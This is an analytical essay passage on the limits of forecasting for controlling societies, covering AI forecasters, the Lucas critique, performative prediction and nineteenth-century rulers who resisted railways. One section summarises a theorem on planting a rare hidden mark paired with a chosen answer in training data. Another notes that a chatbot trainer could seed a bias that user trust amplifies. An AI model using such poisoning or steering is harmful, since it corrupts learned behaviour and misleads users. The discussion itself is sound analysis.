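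These averages are more useful than they look. Suppose the best AI's probabilities are accurate and it faces many questions that the market puts at 50 percent. It could average 62 percent on the events that happen by sorting the questions into two equal groups, one in which about 75 percent of the events happen and one in which about 25 percent do. A ruler facing forty such threats could then guard against the likelier twenty. About fifteen of those would materialise, along with about five of the twenty left unguarded. The ruler would have a large advantage over a rival who had only the market price, but the regime would still need to survive the five unguarded threats.

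### Forecasting the effect of an action

Forecasting tournaments mostly test predictions of what will happen, but controlling a society requires conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if a given condition were met. AI systems seem to be weaker at these. The Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Scott Alexander published *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on Astral Codex Ten in November 2026, and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

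Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a ruler. For example, voters may turn to the opposition because the economy is already failing, and it may keep failing after the election. A forecaster would then be right that a bad economy is more likely if the opposition wins, but a ruler could be wrong to conclude that the opposition's policies would damage the economy.

One remedy is to ask the same question under many background conditions and compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but manageable for an AI system. At least one company does something like this, though according to Alexander there are no studies of how well it works.

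Such forecasts are hard to check because only one version of history happens. The Institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game about the growth of civilisations. They can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see what difference it makes. The game is much simpler than a society, but it may at least show how much less accurately an AI predicts what an action would cause than what will happen.

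### Individual lives and simulated populations

Individual lives have proved hard to predict, which is a problem for a controller who hopes to forecast society from forecasts of its members. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when a child reached fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had almost 13,000 pieces of information about the families from earlier years. The best entries explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and material hardship, and only about a twentieth of the variation in the other four outcomes. They did only slightly better than a simple model with four inputs.

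Newer methods have done better at predicting one outcome, death. Germans Savcisens and colleagues (2024) trained a model called life2vec on Danish registers that record people's jobs, incomes, health and addresses. They tested it on people aged 35 to 65, half of whom died within four years, and it correctly predicted whether a person would die in about 78 percent of cases. Both teams predicted how people's lives would go, but neither tested conditional forecasts of how an official's actions could change them.

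A society can be predictable even if the individuals in it are not. If each of a million households has a 10 percent chance of eviction, and the evictions are independent, the number evicted will nearly always be within 1,000 of 100,000. But a recession raises the risk for every household at once, and neighbours imitate one another, so the real total can vary far more. A revolt is an extreme case, because each person's decision to join depends on how many others have joined.

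Researchers have also begun to simulate populations with language models. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) arranged two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans, then gave each transcript to a model and told it to answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, as that person would. The model's answers matched the participants' answers 85 percent as well as the participants matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. This test covered only attitudes that people already had, so it involved no conditional forecast. The team also ran small-scale conditional tests by repeating five published experiments on the simulated people, who reproduced four of the five effects, as the human participants did.

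Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) tested conditional forecasts more directly by asking the language model GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments, in which researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, and the model did equally well on experiments that were still unpublished when its training ended.

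Predicting how particular people will respond to something new is much harder. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of individuals from their answers to about 500 questions, then compared the twins' responses with those of the same people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the two sets of responses averaged only about 0.2. Some of the studies were experiments, so the comparison partly tested conditional forecasts.

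These results suggest that a government could already use a language model to choose between two slogans. They are weaker evidence that it could use one to predict the effects of a new constitution, because survey experiments mostly record what people say just after reading something. A constitution affects people for decades, during which they argue about it, organise and have children who never lived under the old one.

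### Why accuracy falls with distance

More skilled forecasters can predict events further ahead. Superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen and which would not, as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues described in Hindustan Times. But most governments last longer than 300 days.

Few good records of forecasting accuracy exist over longer periods. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

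Tetlock and colleagues (2023) checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders, even over the shorter periods. Accuracy also fell faster with time for borders. The researchers had deliberately chosen things that change slowly, so the results probably overstate how accurate long-range forecasting is in general. The forecasters predicted what would happen and did not compare the effects of different policies.

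Long-range forecasters also get little practice. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out that they must wait years to learn whether they were right, and that habits suited to short questions may hurt them on long ones. For example, someone who does well on short questions by assuming that things change slowly could be badly wrong over thirty years. Researchers could test AI systems without the wait if they could remove all of a system's knowledge of modern events and then ask it to predict those events.

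Practice would not remove every obstacle, because small events can have large effects. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, the order in which a few early adopters arrive can decide which technology wins, and many other small events may grow in a similar way. Suppose the errors in a forecaster's picture of society double every year. Halving the initial errors then gains only one more year of useful forecasts, and gaining ten years requires errors about a thousand times smaller. Nobody knows the true rate, and it must vary by subject. The number of forty-year-olds in 2050 is much easier to predict than their politics. But wherever errors grow like this, MacAskill could be right that AI will see further ahead, and the gain could still be only a few years.

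Societies also undergo changes that have no precedent in the data. A model trained on forty years of one regime has no example of that regime's collapse, although researchers who model state failure try to get around this by using data from many countries. If there is a 5 percent chance each year of a break that makes past patterns useless, the chance of avoiding one is 60 percent over ten years, 28 percent over twenty-five and 0.6 percent over a century. Schwarz mentions an outstanding human forecaster who expects to lose to AI on familiar, near-term questions but to have a huge advantage in a world transformed by advanced AI. Schwarz thinks AI will eventually master the imagination this requires, but admits that it is hard to test.

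### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that some surprises are logically impossible to predict. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* summarizes the argument from his book *The Poverty of Historicism*. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, because people cannot "anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Popper concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, and that there can be no science of history that forecasts societies as physics forecasts the planets.

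Popper limited this conclusion to developments that new knowledge may influence. He accepted that social scientists can predict what will follow under stated conditions, which is the kind of prediction someone trying to control a society needs. A government could therefore know that a bread subsidy would calm a city next winter without knowing what people will invent two generations later.

Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that people make sensible plans for climate change, even though social and technological development is just as unpredictable in Popper's sense. He thinks forecasting the arrival of dangerous AI is harder than forecasting the climate of 2100, but the same kind of problem. The essay responds that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, which always hold, while technology forecasts rest on trends, which can stop. This slightly overstates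 the contrast, because the climate of 2100 also depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit, which no physical law determines.

A more direct reply is that forecasters can estimate the chance of a discovery without knowing its content. For example, someone can give odds that mathematicians will prove a theorem without having the proof. Popper's argument does not rule out such estimates, but they may be inaccurate. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, but AI solved one within months.

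Knowing the odds of future events may not be enough to control a society. A ruler who expects some disruptive invention within twenty years can build up reserves, but would have to know roughly what the invention is to suppress it. The ruler could instead restrict research everywhere, or stay in power until the technological maturity that MacAskill describes. Once knowledge stopped growing, Popper's argument would no longer apply, because its first premise would no longer be true. But a ruler who could halt research worldwide would already have most of the power that the forecasts were meant to secure.

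The same limits affect people who want early warning of a lock-in. Several scenarios they worry about depend on AI, and Alexander says leading forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated its progress every year. Some experts attribute this to a single run of bad luck, since all AI capabilities tend to advance together. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from how often similar things have happened works badly for a technology changing so fast.

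Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty to slow AI down, with checks on activity in data centres. FutureSearch's system put the chance at 1 percent and Preseen's at 2.2 percent. People in Alexander's movement are putting much of their money and effort into such a treaty. He did not give up hope, because he thought the question was probably outside the range where AI forecasters are reliable. But he admitted that he had rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his views.

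## Inflation policy, polls and chatbots: when people respond to a forecast

Forecasting tournaments mostly ask about events that the forecasters cannot influence. But when a government acts on its forecasts, people may change their behaviour in response. Economists learned this from the Phillips curve.

In 1958 the economist William Phillips reported that British wages between 1861 and 1957 had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Others found a similar pattern in the United States, and many came to believe that a government could choose lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation. But in the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together in many countries. Higher oil prices were partly to blame, but Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had already argued in 1968 that the trade-off would disappear once people came to expect inflation.

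Suppose that unemployment, u, follows

u = 5 − 0.5 × (i − e)

where i is inflation and e is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages, all in percent. Inflation above expectations makes labour cheaper than employers had planned for, so they hire more. If people have expected 2 percent for many years, an economist who plots the data will find that u = 6 − 0.5 × i. This formula forecasts well for as long as expectations stay put.

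A government that wants 4 percent unemployment will conclude that it needs 4 percent inflation, and at first this works. Once people expect 4 percent inflation, unemployment returns to 5 percent while inflation stays at 4 percent. To hold unemployment at 4 percent, the government would have to keep inflation two points above expectations. If expectations take a year to catch up, inflation would have to be 4 percent in the first year, then 6, 8 and 10 percent in the following years.

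In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas turned this into a general objection, now known as the Lucas critique. The numbers in an economic model, such as the 6 in the second formula, summarise decisions that people made under the old policy. A new policy gives them reason to decide differently, so the numbers change. Lucas accepted that the large models of the time forecast well over short periods and would improve, but argued that this was no evidence that they could be used to compare policies.

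Forecasters ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and shifted a formula up or down when its recent errors all ran in the same direction. These habits make sense if the equations' coefficients drift. If a coefficient moves by a random amount of about 0.1 each quarter, next quarter's forecast loses little accuracy. But after twenty-five years, the coefficient will typically be about 1.0 away from where it began, and the uncertainty keeps growing.

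The critique applies even when nobody is fooled. Suppose households spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income that they expect to last, and save windfalls. If a third of the past variation in income was lasting, they will have spent, on average, only 30 cents of each extra dollar. A government that used this figure to plan a permanent tax cut would expect households to spend 30 cents of each dollar, when they would actually spend 90.

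When a policy does depend on fooling people, its effect weakens with use. In Lucas's account of the Phillips curve, producers who see their own prices rise can't tell whether customers want more of their product or all prices are rising, so they judge from experience. If shifts in demand between products have had a variance of 3, and surprises in monetary policy a variance of 1, producers will attribute three-quarters of an unexpected price rise to demand for their own product. If the government makes its surprises three times as large, their variance becomes 9, and producers will attribute only a quarter to demand. Each point of surprise inflation then has a third of its former effect on output.

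Lucas and his followers hoped to escape the problem by modelling how people and firms make decisions. They would estimate things that a policy presumably doesn't change, such as people's tastes and firms' technology, and use these to work out what people would do under any policy. This helps. For example, a model that includes e correctly forecasts that the gain in employment will fade.

But economists also have to model people's expectations, and they usually assume that people predict future prices correctly. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) calls it "mind-boggling" that Lucas's followers thought such models were immune to the critique. The assumption is least plausible just after a government adopts a new policy, before people have learned how it works. Also, if people suspect that the government will follow a model's advice, they will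 act on that suspicion before the advice arrives, so a model estimated as if policy would never change was wrong about their behavior from the start.

Lucas thought that people would usually adapt slowly, so a controller may benefit for some years before the relationship breaks down. Policymakers treated the Phillips curve as a set of choices between inflation and unemployment for roughly a decade, which is long enough for a government to win one or two elections.

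### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could successfully forecast an economy in public, because a forecast with enough authority would change what businesses did and so make itself wrong. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes two replies from 1954, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon. All three accepted that a forecast can change the outcome, but argued that a forecaster could in principle allow for the change.

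Simon's case was an election poll. Suppose a poll showing a candidate with share p leads to a vote of 0.4 + 0.3p, because some voters like to back a winner. If the pollster publishes 50 percent, the candidate gets 55 percent, and if the pollster publishes 70 percent, the candidate gets 61 percent. The poll comes true only if p = 0.4 + 0.3p, which gives p = 0.4/0.7, or about 57.1 percent. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

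A pollster who doesn't know the formula could approach an accurate forecast by polling repeatedly and publishing each result. Publishing 50 percent moves support to 55, publishing 55 moves it to 56.5, and publishing 56.5 moves it to 56.95. Each round, the gap between the published figure and the resulting support shrinks to 30 percent of its previous size, because the formula multiplies p by 0.3.

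At least one fixed point exists if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. A candidate's vote share can't be below 0 or above 100 percent, so it is at or above a forecast of 0 and at or below a forecast of 100. If it changes smoothly as the forecast rises, it must equal the forecast somewhere in that range. A jump can prevent this. Suppose a candidate gets 60 percent after any poll that puts her at 50 or below, but 45 percent after any poll that puts her higher, because some supporters then stay at home, so that no published figure comes true.

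The theorem answers Morgenstern, but it gives a controller little power. Only one published forecast can turn out to be right, and the voters' behaviour determines which. A pollster willing to be wrong could move the vote anywhere between 40 and 70 percent, though probably not for long. Voters who see a candidate win 40 percent after a forecast of zero will stop trusting the polls, and the 0.3 will shrink.

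A forecaster has more choice with inflation. A central bank can announce that it expects 2 percent inflation, and if people believe it, they will set wages and prices accordingly, which helps make the forecast true. The same would work with 3 percent. In both cases inflation equals expected inflation, so unemployment in the formula above is 5 percent. The bank's announcements therefore give it some control over inflation but no lasting control over unemployment.

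### Two forecasts that would both come true

A bank run shows what a forecaster can do when more than one forecast would come true if people believed it. Suppose that 5 percent of a bank's depositors need their money this week and another 5 percent will leave it there whatever happens. The bank can't repay everyone at once, so each of the remaining 90 percent will withdraw if they expect the share of depositors withdrawing to reach a certain threshold. These thresholds are spread evenly from 30 to 70 percent of all depositors. A newspaper that everyone trusts publishes a forecast of withdrawals.

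| Published forecast | Withdrawals that follow |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 5% |
| 45% | 38.75% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 61.25% |
| 70% | 95% |
| 95% | 95% |

Forecasts of 5, 50 and 95 percent all come true, but the middle one is unstable. If the newspaper publishes 55 percent and keeps updating its forecast to match what depositors now intend, the figure climbs to 95. If it starts at 45 percent, the figure falls to 5. The newspaper can therefore choose whether the bank collapses, and nobody could tell from its record that it had chosen, because its forecast will be accurate in both cases.

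Unlike the pollster, the newspaper can influence people without giving up its credibility. Once people start to follow one another, as they do with competing technologies, it may not need to forecast again. Some political loyalties may work like this. If people support a regime only because they expect others to, the regime may last because it has convinced everyone that it will.

The newspaper's influence depends on the rules depositors act under. If the government guarantees all deposits, nobody has a reason to withdraw just because others might, and about 5 percent of depositors will withdraw no matter what the newspaper publishes.

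### Secrecy and defiance

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which don't influence events. A controller might therefore keep its forecasts secret, but secrecy protects them from people's responses only until the controller acts. Most people never saw the models behind inflation policy, but they saw prices rising and asked for higher wages. Secrecy works better if the action is also hidden, or if people have no time to respond.

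People may also defy a public forecast on purpose. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, Véliz recalls that before their 1971 boxing match, Muhammad Ali predicted that Joe Frazier would be "no contest". According to Véliz, this made Frazier fight harder than ever, and Ali suffered his first defeat.

A single determined person can make any yes-or-no forecast fail by doing the opposite. A crowd that contains such people may still be predictable. Suppose 60 percent of voters would support a proposal, and then a tenth of the public decides to defy the polls, so that the more support a poll shows, the more of this group vote against. The vote in favour becomes

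0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (1 − p)

which has a fixed point at about 58.2 percent. The rebels move the result by less than two points, and a pollster who knows about them can still be right. If everyone were a rebel, the vote would be 1 − p. A poll of 50 percent would come true, but a pollster who simply published the previous result might swing between 60 and 40 percent for ever.

People also need to know the forecast to defy it. Véliz's advice to defy predictions is of little use to a job applicant if the employer's software rejects them and nobody tells them why.

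### Software that learns from its own effects

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning, where the standard theory assumes that a model does not affect the data it learns from. Suppose a bank's model predicts that a borrower is likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Later the bank retrains the model on the new defaults and changes its rates, which changes the data again.

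A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so that retraining gives back the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to such a model if

ε × β / γ < 1

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β measures how strongly a change in the data affects the model, and γ measures how steeply the penalty for error grows as the model moves away from its best fit. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most this ratio, much as each new poll left 30 percent of the gap.

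If people respond too strongly, the guarantee fails and retraining may never settle. This is more likely to happen to a controller whose predictions matter a great deal. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) offers a way around this problem. Some learning methods guarantee an average error close to that of the best single model in hindsight. If the controller uses one of these methods and then picks at random among the models it produced, the result is approximately stable however the population responds.

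A stable model may not have the best score. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance is 70 percent after a forecast of 50 percent, and any other forecast shifts it by a quarter of the forecast's distance from 50. The last column gives the expected Brier score, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Actual chance | Brier score |
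|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the forecast's effect | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Uses the stable forecast | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Minimises the score | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The forecaster with the best score is wrong by ten percentage points. Exaggerating the forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Compared with the stable forecast, exaggerating adds 0.010 to the part of the score due to the forecaster's error but subtracts 0.019 from the part due to chance, which a forecaster without influence can't reduce.

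Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of improving a score "learning" and "steering". They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that such a model produces never contradict it. A government that settled on a stable model of its citizens could miss a much better policy because its data would give no sign of it.

To steer people deliberately, a controller has to know how they respond to its predictions, and it may not be able to learn this from ordinary records. If a bank always gives similar borrowers the same score, it may be unable to separate the effect of the score from the effect of the traits the score was based on. To separate them, the bank may have to experiment on its customers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe circumstances in which researchers can distinguish the two effects, for example when the bank has recorded its predictions and made some of them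 partly at random.

Judging a warning by whether it came true runs into the same difficulty. Schools across Wisconsin have used software that predicts which pupils will drop out. If teachers respond to the warnings with effective help, many of those pupils will stay, and the software will look inaccurate as a result.

### How far a platform can move its users

In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed a measure of how much a company can steer its users. A company's performative power is the largest average change it could cause in its users' behaviour or data, for example by switching to a different prediction model. They proved that this quantity limits what a company can gain from steering, so a company with no performative power can do no better than learn from the data it has.

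In their theoretical model, a monopoly has the most power, particularly if it can tailor its predictions to each user. Two companies that offer interchangeable services have none, because users can switch if either company tries to push them. A second trusted newspaper would similarly weaken the first one's influence over the bank's depositors, but most people can't switch governments so easily.

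Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this sort of power in Google's search results. They collected about 57,000 searches over five months from more than 80 people using a browser extension that rearranged their results at random. Moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 42 percent on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When a lower position was combined with advertisements or shopping boxes, the loss reached 66 percent.

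The experiment is relevant to the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service, which the European Union's highest court upheld in 2024. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an example of what the measurements could mean for a rival. Suppose a site gets 80 percent of its search visitors through Google, 70 percent of them while it ranks first or second, and the average effect of demotion is a fifth smaller than 66 percent. Google could then influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30 percent, of the site's traffic.

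This is substantial power over which link people click in the next few seconds. The experiment did not test whether Google could change what people want, or whether they would switch to another search engine if the results stayed poor for years.

Users can also steer the software. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a theorem about a group that adds a rare hidden mark to its data and pairs the mark with the answer it wants the software to learn. If the group makes up a share α of the data, and the mark otherwise appears with frequency ξ, the software will give the desired answer for marked data with a probability of at least

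1 − ξ × (1 − α)/α

If 1 percent of users take part and the mark otherwise appears once in 10,000 cases, this comes to 99 percent. The basic theorem assumes the company fits its data as well as possible, and a company that spotted the mark could filter it out. Still, people have a way to mislead a controller that learns from them.

### Chatbots and convergence that nobody plans

People and prediction software can also settle on an outcome that nobody chose. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a loop in which people learn from a chatbot and its developers train it on what people write. In their model, one AI system and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number. At each step, every person takes a noisy measurement and reports a belief to the AI, which combines the reports and broadcasts the result. People then combine that result with their own measurements.

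The trouble is that people treat the broadcast as independent evidence when it already contains their own reports, so they count the same evidence twice. Let a be the weight the AI gives to each person's report, and b the weight each person gives to the AI's broadcast. Each time a belief goes out from the AI to everyone and back again, its weight is multiplied by

(N − 1) × a × b

If this number is below 1, the echoes fade and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while new measurements accumulate at a steady rate, and the group becomes ever more confident in a false answer. After fifty rounds, a piece of evidence has 117 times its original weight if the number is 1.1, and almost none if it is 0.9.

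For 100 people, weights of just over 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues point out that much larger groups won't necessarily cross it, because people tend to give each person less weight in a bigger group. The basic model keeps the weights fixed, but real users who kept finding the chatbot at odds with their own experience might trust it less, which could bring the loop back below the threshold.

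The team also ran a simulation with 100 artificial people, all simulated by the language model GPT-4.1 Nano. The same model simulated an authority that summarized everyone's opinions, and each artificial person then consulted the summary. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and included whether population decline would be good for young people. Opinions on every topic ended up bunched near one end of the scale. Because the researchers told the artificial people how far to trust the authority and gave them no new outside evidence, the simulation shows how such a loop might work but doesn't measure how strong it is among real people.

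The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT's underlying models over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5.

The evidence that model updates mattered is stronger. On all three dates when a new version replaced an old one, the trend in variety turned downwards on the researchers' main measure, although other measures gave a different result for one of the dates. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

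Qiu and colleagues call these findings preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They did not test whether anyone's beliefs had become false or hard to change, and people who raise a narrower range of ideas with a chatbot may still disagree about them.

Personal assistants could slow change in another way, by tying each user to the past. In a model by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, everyone has an AI assistant that estimates its user's values from past behaviour and pulls the user towards that estimate. Meanwhile social conditions change, and so do the values that suit them best. Let v be the yearly change in those ideal values, w the share of the gap that people close each year by learning from experience, s the strength of the assistant's pull, and r the rate at which it updates its estimate. If everyone's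 values move in step, the model's equations imply that people trail behind conditions by

(v/w) × (1 + s/r)

With w at 0.2 and no assistant, people lag behind the world by five years' worth of change. An assistant with a pull of 0.3 and an update rate of 0.1 increases the lag to twenty years, but one with an update rate of 0.5 increases it to only eight. Users in this model keep relying on an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are wrong about the world. Tomašev and colleagues recommend assistants that adapt.

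AI can also weaken mistaken beliefs. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

Neither model includes anyone who controls the outcome or wants it, but whoever trains the chatbot could exploit the loop that Qiu and colleagues describe. Above the threshold, they could add a small bias at the start and let users' trust amplify it.

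### Are predictions mainly instruments of power?

Véliz's *Prophecy* (2026) argues that predictions are often power plays. In one example, Louis XI of France had decided to kill an astrologer. The king asked when the astrologer would die, and the astrologer answered that it would be three days before the king. Louis let him live. The astrologer did not know when either man would die, but he knew how the king would respond to the forecast.

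Véliz goes further and argues that predictions about people become more accurate because someone is determining what those people do. The coin and bank examples give this some support, since in both a good record might reflect influence as much as knowledge. The forecaster with the best score earned it partly by changing the coin, and the newspaper could be right about either of two opposite outcomes.

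But the argument holds only when people respond to a prediction in ways that make it more likely to come true. If a candidate will get 57 percent whatever the polls show, pollsters can become more accurate only by learning more about voters. And if an app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers may switch to that road and fill it up, so the app's influence makes its prediction less accurate. Researchers therefore have to measure case by case how much of a forecaster's accuracy comes from its power, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did for clicks.

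Véliz also holds that a country is democratic only if nobody knows who will win its elections. This seems too strong. Voters can remain free to choose someone else even when everyone knows that a popular candidate will win. The test is whether the result would have been different if voters had wanted a different one, and an accurate forecast is possible either way.

Martin Cohen, reviewing Véliz's book in *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (The Philosopher, 2026), objects that its remedy amounts to opting out of society. He argues that people who want to stop the bombing of civilians or protect nature have to care about possible futures and worldly power. The same goes for people who want to prevent a harmful lock-in.

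Véliz is more persuasive about surveillance. The book calls surveillance and prediction "partners in crime in the struggle for power", in a passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas. Véliz argues that companies and governments would be less interested in watching people if they weren't trying to predict their lives. A controller that chooses forecasts for their effects needs even more information than one that only wants to be right, because it has to learn how people react to different forecasts. Limits on collecting such data, or on experimenting with what people see, would therefore make people harder to steer.

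## Railways in Austria and Russia: rulers who blocked reform because of where it led

A ruler who can't control how people respond to a change may still be able to block it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, argue that the emperors of Austria and Russia did this in the first half of the nineteenth century. On this account, both resisted railways and factories because they expected industry to create political rivals, such as a rich middle class that would want a share of power and an urban working class that might revolt.

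Francis I of Austria reigned from 1792 to 1835. After the French Revolution, his senior officials came to believe that industrial workers spread revolutionary ideas, so they opposed large enterprises and tried to keep the population on the land. Francis rejected plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", according to a historian whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote. They write that the first railway was built only after he died, and that the government of his minister Metternich kept the same policies until the revolution of 1848.

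Nicholas I of Russia took the throne in 1825, during an attempted coup by army officers, and reigned for thirty years. Acemoglu and Robinson write that Russia built only one railway line in that time. The historians they cite say the state feared that industry would gather discontented workers in the cities, that railways would let them move around, and that education would turn people against the monarchy.

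### Why a ruler would turn down growth

A ruler might refuse economic growth even though it gives him more to tax and makes his subjects more content. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this to the "political replacement effect", which means that a reform can make the country richer and still make the ruler easier to replace.

In their model, a reform multiplies output by α. The ruler has an advantage over challengers, μ, which is γ times as large if the old order stays in place. The chance of keeping power is ½ + μ after a reform and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) without one, with both limited to the range from 0 to 1. The α − 1 is there because subjects know that a new ruler would reform, so they gain that much by replacing one who won't. The ruler reforms if

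α × (chance of keeping power after reform) ≥ (chance of keeping power without reform)

The table shows what happens if the reform raises output by 10 percent and γ is 3.

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Keeps power after reforming | Keeps power after refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | Reform |
| 0.15 | 65% | 85% | Refuse |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | Reform |

A ruler with no advantage has to reform to stay popular, and a completely secure one can reform without risk. With these numbers, only rulers whose advantage lies between about 0.08 and 0.41 refuse to reform. Acemoglu and Robinson place Austria and Russia in this middle range. They think British landowners accepted industry because their position was safe, and that the Prussian landowners, the Junkers, accepted it after the 1850s, once they had allied with the industrialists.

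It is hard to tell in advance who belongs in the theory's middle group. Nicholas appointed every minister and could veto any policy, so he might look more secure than any British lord. The theory fits him only if he still had good reason to fear being overthrown.

On a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100, manufacturing per person between 1800 and 1860 rose from 16 to 64 in Britain, but only from 7 to 11 in Austria-Hungary and from 6 to 8 in Russia. Spain's figures matched Austria-Hungary's, and Italy grew more slowly than either. Countries could fall behind for other reasons, so these figures don't show that blocking reform held Austria-Hungary and Russia back. Acemoglu and Robinson call their reading of the history speculative and say it needs statistical testing.

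### What the emperors did about railways

Austria had a railway well before Francis died. Klein (1964) recounts in *Von den Anfängen des Eisenbahnbaues in Österreich* that the engineer Franz Anton von Gerstner received a charter on 7 September 1824 for a line from Budweis in Bohemia to the Danube. Horses pulled the wagons. Officials supported the project, while carters, innkeepers and owners of land along the route resisted it. The whole line to Linz opened in August 1832, shortly after Francis and the empress travelled on it.

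The evidence of political fear is better for steam railways. In 1829 Franz Riepl, a professor in Vienna, proposed a line across the empire from Galicia to the Adriatic, and the banker Salomon Rothschild took up the northern part. *Named for Imperial Highnesses*, an online history of the Habsburg railways, says that Francis rejected Rothschild's first application as a danger to absolutism. But Strach's 1898 history of the empire's railways says that leading officials thought railways were a passing fashion, and that the unsettled political situation added to the delay. Klein says that Francis looked kindly on the plan, but also describes him as suspicious of anyone with new ideas.

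Rothschild's bank applied again on 15 April 1835, six weeks after Francis died, and received its charter the following March. The timing suggests that Francis had been an obstacle. But Strach adds that by then people on the continent had heard more about the success of English railways, so Francis might have given way too had he lived.

Metternich's government later built railways. According to Klein, Metternich had been a patron of Riepl's plan. In December 1841 the government decided to build lines at its own expense, and more than half of the route from Vienna to Trieste was ready before the revolution of 1848. During the revolution, the government began the hardest section, over the Semmering pass, partly to give rebellious unemployed people work far from the capital.

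The authorities also made railways less dangerous to themselves. At first, passengers from Vienna had to collect a police permit the day before they travelled and hand it back on their return. Vienna's East Station had to be a low building, so that guns in the nearby Arsenal would have a clear line of fire to the city centre in an uprising.

In Russia, Emperor Nicholas was more enthusiastic about railways than his ministers were. According to Kolpakov (2021), in *Polemics of the 1830-1840s on Railway Transport Role*, Gerstner, who had left Austria, sent Nicholas a plan in January 1835. It would have linked St Petersburg, Moscow, Nizhny Novgorod and Kazan, with a branch to a southern port, either Odessa or Taganrog. Gerstner wanted free state land, permanent ownership of the lines and a twenty-year monopoly on building railways anywhere in the empire.

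Count Toll, who ran the transport department, replied that Russia had long waterways and an unsuitable climate. The finance minister, Kankrin, doubted that freight would pay, worried about the forests that would be cut down to fuel the engines, and saw little military use for railways because moving troops would take so many wagons. The government was also deep in debt after a war with Turkey and a Polish uprising. Kankrin did warn of unrest, but he expected it from peasants who would lose their income from carting, not from factory workers or an ambitious middle class. The head of the secret police sat on the committee, yet most of the objections Kolpakov reports were about money.

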